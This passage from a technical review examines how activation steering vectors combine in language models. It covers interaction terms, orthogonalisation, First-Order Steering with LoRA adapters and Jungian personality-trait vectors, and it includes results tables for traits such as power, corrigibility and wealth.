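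Sensitivity reflects both side effects and interactions. If the second vector raised the measured score by exactly 1 per unit of its coefficient, regardless of the first vector's coefficient, the sensitivity on this grid would be 1.29 even though the two vectors' effects add perfectly.

They also used a more informative measure, the range of the score as the first vector's coefficient varied from −1 to 1, recorded once with the second coefficient at −1 and once at +1. If the effects were additive, the two ranges would be equal, because the second vector would only shift the whole curve up or down.

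| Measured trait | Second trait | Cosine similarity | Range with second at −1 | Range with second at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Coordination | 0.87 | 0.77 | 2.28 |
| Coordination | Corrigibility | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1.65 |
| Corrigibility | Power | 0.75 | 2.78 | 2.55 |
| Power | Wealth | 0.73 | 3.98 | 1.84 |
| Corrigibility | Wealth | 0.30 | 5.32 | 4.86 |
| Wealth | Myopia | 0.03 | 1.93 | 1.20 |

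For power with coordination, the ranges differ by a factor of about three, so these effects are far from additive. If the highest and lowest scores lie at the two ends of the sweep, the difference between the ranges is an interaction term, about +1.5 logits in the first row and −2.1 in the fourth. This would not hold for a curve that peaks in the middle, because the range is the maximum minus the minimum. The averages over the ten overlapping pairings, 1.55 at one end and 1.79 at the other, are close because the interactions have different signs, which hides the non-additivity.

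Strong overlap and high strength together can explain much of this. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.87 have a sum of length 1.93 when both coefficients are 1, and 0.51 when the coefficients have opposite signs. Adding both with the same sign is therefore close to adding one vector at nearly twice the strength. The score for the power vector alone peaks at an unscaled coefficient of about 0.5 and then falls. Adding a second vector of similar length at the same coefficient would raise the total strength along the power direction to about 0.94, well past the peak, even though each vector alone is within its useful range.

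### What orthogonalising changes

Ogasawara and colleagues propose two remedies, which they usually combine. One is to set the activation to a target value along each steering direction instead of adding a fixed amount. An activation already at that value then doesn't change.

If two vectors overlap, setting the activation's component along each to a target value in turn gives a result that depends on the order. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the activation has no component along either, and the targets are 1 along the first and −1 along the second. Setting the first target adds the first direction once, which also creates a component of 0.8 along the second. Setting the second target then requires adding −1.8 times the second direction, which changes the component along the first from its target of 1 to −0.44.

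The other remedy, orthogonalisation, removes this dependence on order. It describes the part of the activation that lies in the plane of the two steering vectors as

z₁u₁ + z₂u₂

and treats z₁ and z₂ as independent coordinates. The method sets both coordinates to their targets and converts the result back. Changing z₁ doesn't alter z₂, so the order no longer matters.

The steering vectors still overlap in this procedure. Changing the coordinates by δ₁ and δ₂ and converting back adds δ₁u₁ + δ₂u₂ to the activation, so the later layers receive the same two directions as with plain addition, only with new coefficients. The method does not reduce uᵀHv, and any gain must come from better coefficients for each activation.

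The results mostly fit this account. Across the strongly overlapping pairings, setting the coordinates jointly lowered the average sensitivity from 1.51 to 0.83. Setting one direction at a time gave 0.98 when the measured trait was set first and 0.36 when it was set second. For wealth and myopia, which barely overlap, sensitivity fell from 0.57 to 0.22 with orthogonalisation and 0.23 without it. Setting a value instead of adding one therefore accounts for much of the reduction in sensitivity.

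The two ranges for power with coordination also became more similar, at 3.27 and 3.75, but those for wealth with myopia remained dissimilar, at 2.12 and 1.53.

In the sycophancy example, an orthogonalised version of plain addition raised warmth from 30.0 to 42.0 without changing sycophancy. This gain doesn't follow from the formulas, since a fixed change to the coordinates is the same as ordinary addition. The orthogonalised version presumably used different strengths.

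Strength also mattered more than orthogonalising when the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards three traits at layer 14. The unsteered model passed a toxicity test 89% of the time, and plain addition with unscaled coefficients lowered this to 47%. Restricting each vector to its useful range raised it to 81%. Setting values one direction at a time gave 96%, and adding orthogonalisation to that method gave 95%. Orthogonalising also lowered scores on tests of truthfulness and social bias by a few points.

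### First-Order Steering

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from changes to the model's weights, which tend to combine better than steering vectors do. They train a small weight update, called a LoRA adapter, for each behaviour. Adding several adapters with strengths s₁ and s₂ gives

W(s) = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

where W is an original weight matrix. The activation at a chosen layer is then a function of s₁ and s₂, and its first-order approximation is

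h(s) ≈ h(0) + s₁a₁ + s₂a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the derivatives of the activation with respect to the two strengths. These derivatives are steering vectors, and the approximation combines them by summation. They depend on the prompt, so Kunda and colleagues average them over a dataset.

The approximation has a bound from Taylor's theorem:

‖error‖ ≤ ½‖s‖² · Σᵢ (largest ‖Hᵢ‖ between 0 and s)

Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of entry i of the activation with respect to the strengths, and its norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squared length ‖s‖² is 1 for one behaviour at full strength and 3 for three behaviours, so the bound is up to three times as large for the combination. A separate bound on how much the derivatives vary between prompts grows with the distance between activations in the dataset and with how fast the derivatives change from one activation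 to another.

Both bounds apply only at the steered layer, where they limit the difference between the steered activation and the one that the changed weights would produce. Later computation can still make the two vectors interact, so their effects on the output may not add even when the bounds are small.

The researchers reduce the error with a training method called HeRD-Merging, which adds a correction to the weights for each combination of behaviours. With two behaviours, the update becomes

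s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + η·s₁s₂·R

They train the matrix R to make the changes in log-probability from the separate adapters add up in the combined model, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If each adapter raises the log-odds between two tokens by 2, the training target for the combined model is an increase of 4. They choose the number η partly to keep second derivatives small relative to first derivatives. The correction becomes an extra steering vector with coefficient s₁s₂, so the improved method no longer adds just one vector per behaviour.

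Kunda and colleagues tested steering toward long analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They steered three models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters at one layer each, with every strength set to 0 or 1, and used classifiers to detect the behaviours. First-Order Steering with the correction produced the intended behaviour 46.4% of the time, compared with 42.6% without the correction, 30.3% for the best competing method and 27.4% for ordinary contrastive vectors. The advantage over the strongest competitor was 39 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only 3.3 in Mistral-7B and 0.7 in Gemma-4-E2B.

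These averages can't show whether the effects add, because they mix runs with one, two and three behaviours. An average of 46% could come from 46% in every run, or from 80% for a behaviour alone and 35% in each combination.

A better test of the approximation is to compare the steered models with the weight changes they approximate. The table gives average success rates with the correction, for adapters and steering vectors at all layers.

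| Model | Changed weights | First-Order Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 34.3% |

In Mistral and Gemma, steering loses half or more of the effect. Some of the loss comes from curvature, which the first-order formula omits, and some from averaging over prompts, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. Tests at strengths of 0.25 or 0.5 would help distinguish them, because the error from curvature should shrink faster than the effect at lower strengths.

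### Whether the vectors sum

A joint steering vector can also come directly from data. Zai, Wang and colleagues (*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, 2026) did this for personality traits loosely based on Jung's theory, such as exploring possibilities or checking logical consistency. They had models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and scored each character with a questionnaire. The steering vector for one trait is the average activation of the ten highest-scoring characters minus that of the ten lowest. For two traits, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and computed the vector the same way.

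They then rescaled the joint vector to length 1 and looked for the weighted sum of the two single-trait vectors closest to it. Over twelve pairs of traits, the difference between the joint vector and this sum had an average length of 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. A length of 0.38 means that the joint vector lies about 22 degrees from the plane containing the two single-trait vectors. For unrelated pairs, the averages were 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38, in the same order.

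The single-trait vectors therefore capture most of the joint vector, but the best weights were often unequal. For half of the pairs in Gemma, one weight was at most 0.15, so a single trait accounted for almost the whole joint vector. Part of what the single-trait vectors miss may be noise from averaging over only ten characters. Comparing two vectors for the same trait, computed from different characters, would show how much is noise.

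This experiment tests whether the vectors add, but not whether their effects on behaviour add. Zai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the fitted sum reproduces the joint vector's effect on behaviour. In Llama, they steered with the joint vector for one pair of traits and changed both scores, but that result doesn't show how the separate vectors act in combination.

### Strength, layer, overlap or metric

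The steering results appear to conflict. Kang and colleagues combined attributes with some success, while Ogasawara and colleagues found that simply adding steering vectors makes them interfere with each other. The two studies used different models, layers, strengths and metrics, and their vectors overlapped to different degrees. Neither study varied one of these factors at a time.

If two vectors point in similar directions, steering with one usually moves the other's trait, at any strength. This overlap predicts interactions less well. Corrigibility and power have a cosine similarity of 0.75 but nearly equal ranges in the table above, while wealth and myopia have a similarity of 0.03 but ranges that differ by more than a third.

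High steering strength is the best-supported cause of the large interactions. In the three-trait test, restricting the coefficients undid much of the damage, and adding near-parallel vectors produces a combined push beyond the range in which either works alone. Kang and colleagues chose their strengths carefully but separately for each vector, so their combined vectors may have exceeded the best joint strength.

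Adding vectors at different layers probably isn't essential. When Kang and colleagues combined three attributes, they added two of the vectors at the same layer, and the combination still beat prompting. The metrics account for part of the disagreement, since a harmonic mean can be high when effects interact and low when they add. Ogasawara and colleagues repeated some of their tests with a language model as judge and got roughly similar results, so their findings don't depend entirely on logits.

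Halving both coefficients would help to separate side effects from interactions, because at moderate strengths an interaction shrinks faster than a side effect.

None of these studies reports the interaction term over a grid of two steering coefficients, and none compares a measured interaction with uᵀHv. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the distances along two directions but recorded only where the output crossed a threshold. Ogasawara and colleagues came closest, with 17 values of one coefficient and 9 of the other for each pair of traits. Both sets include zero, so their scores would yield 128 interaction terms per pair. Dividing the terms at the smallest nonzero coefficients by the product of the two coefficients would estimate uᵀHv, and this estimate could be compared with the value computed from a Hessian-vector product on the same questions.
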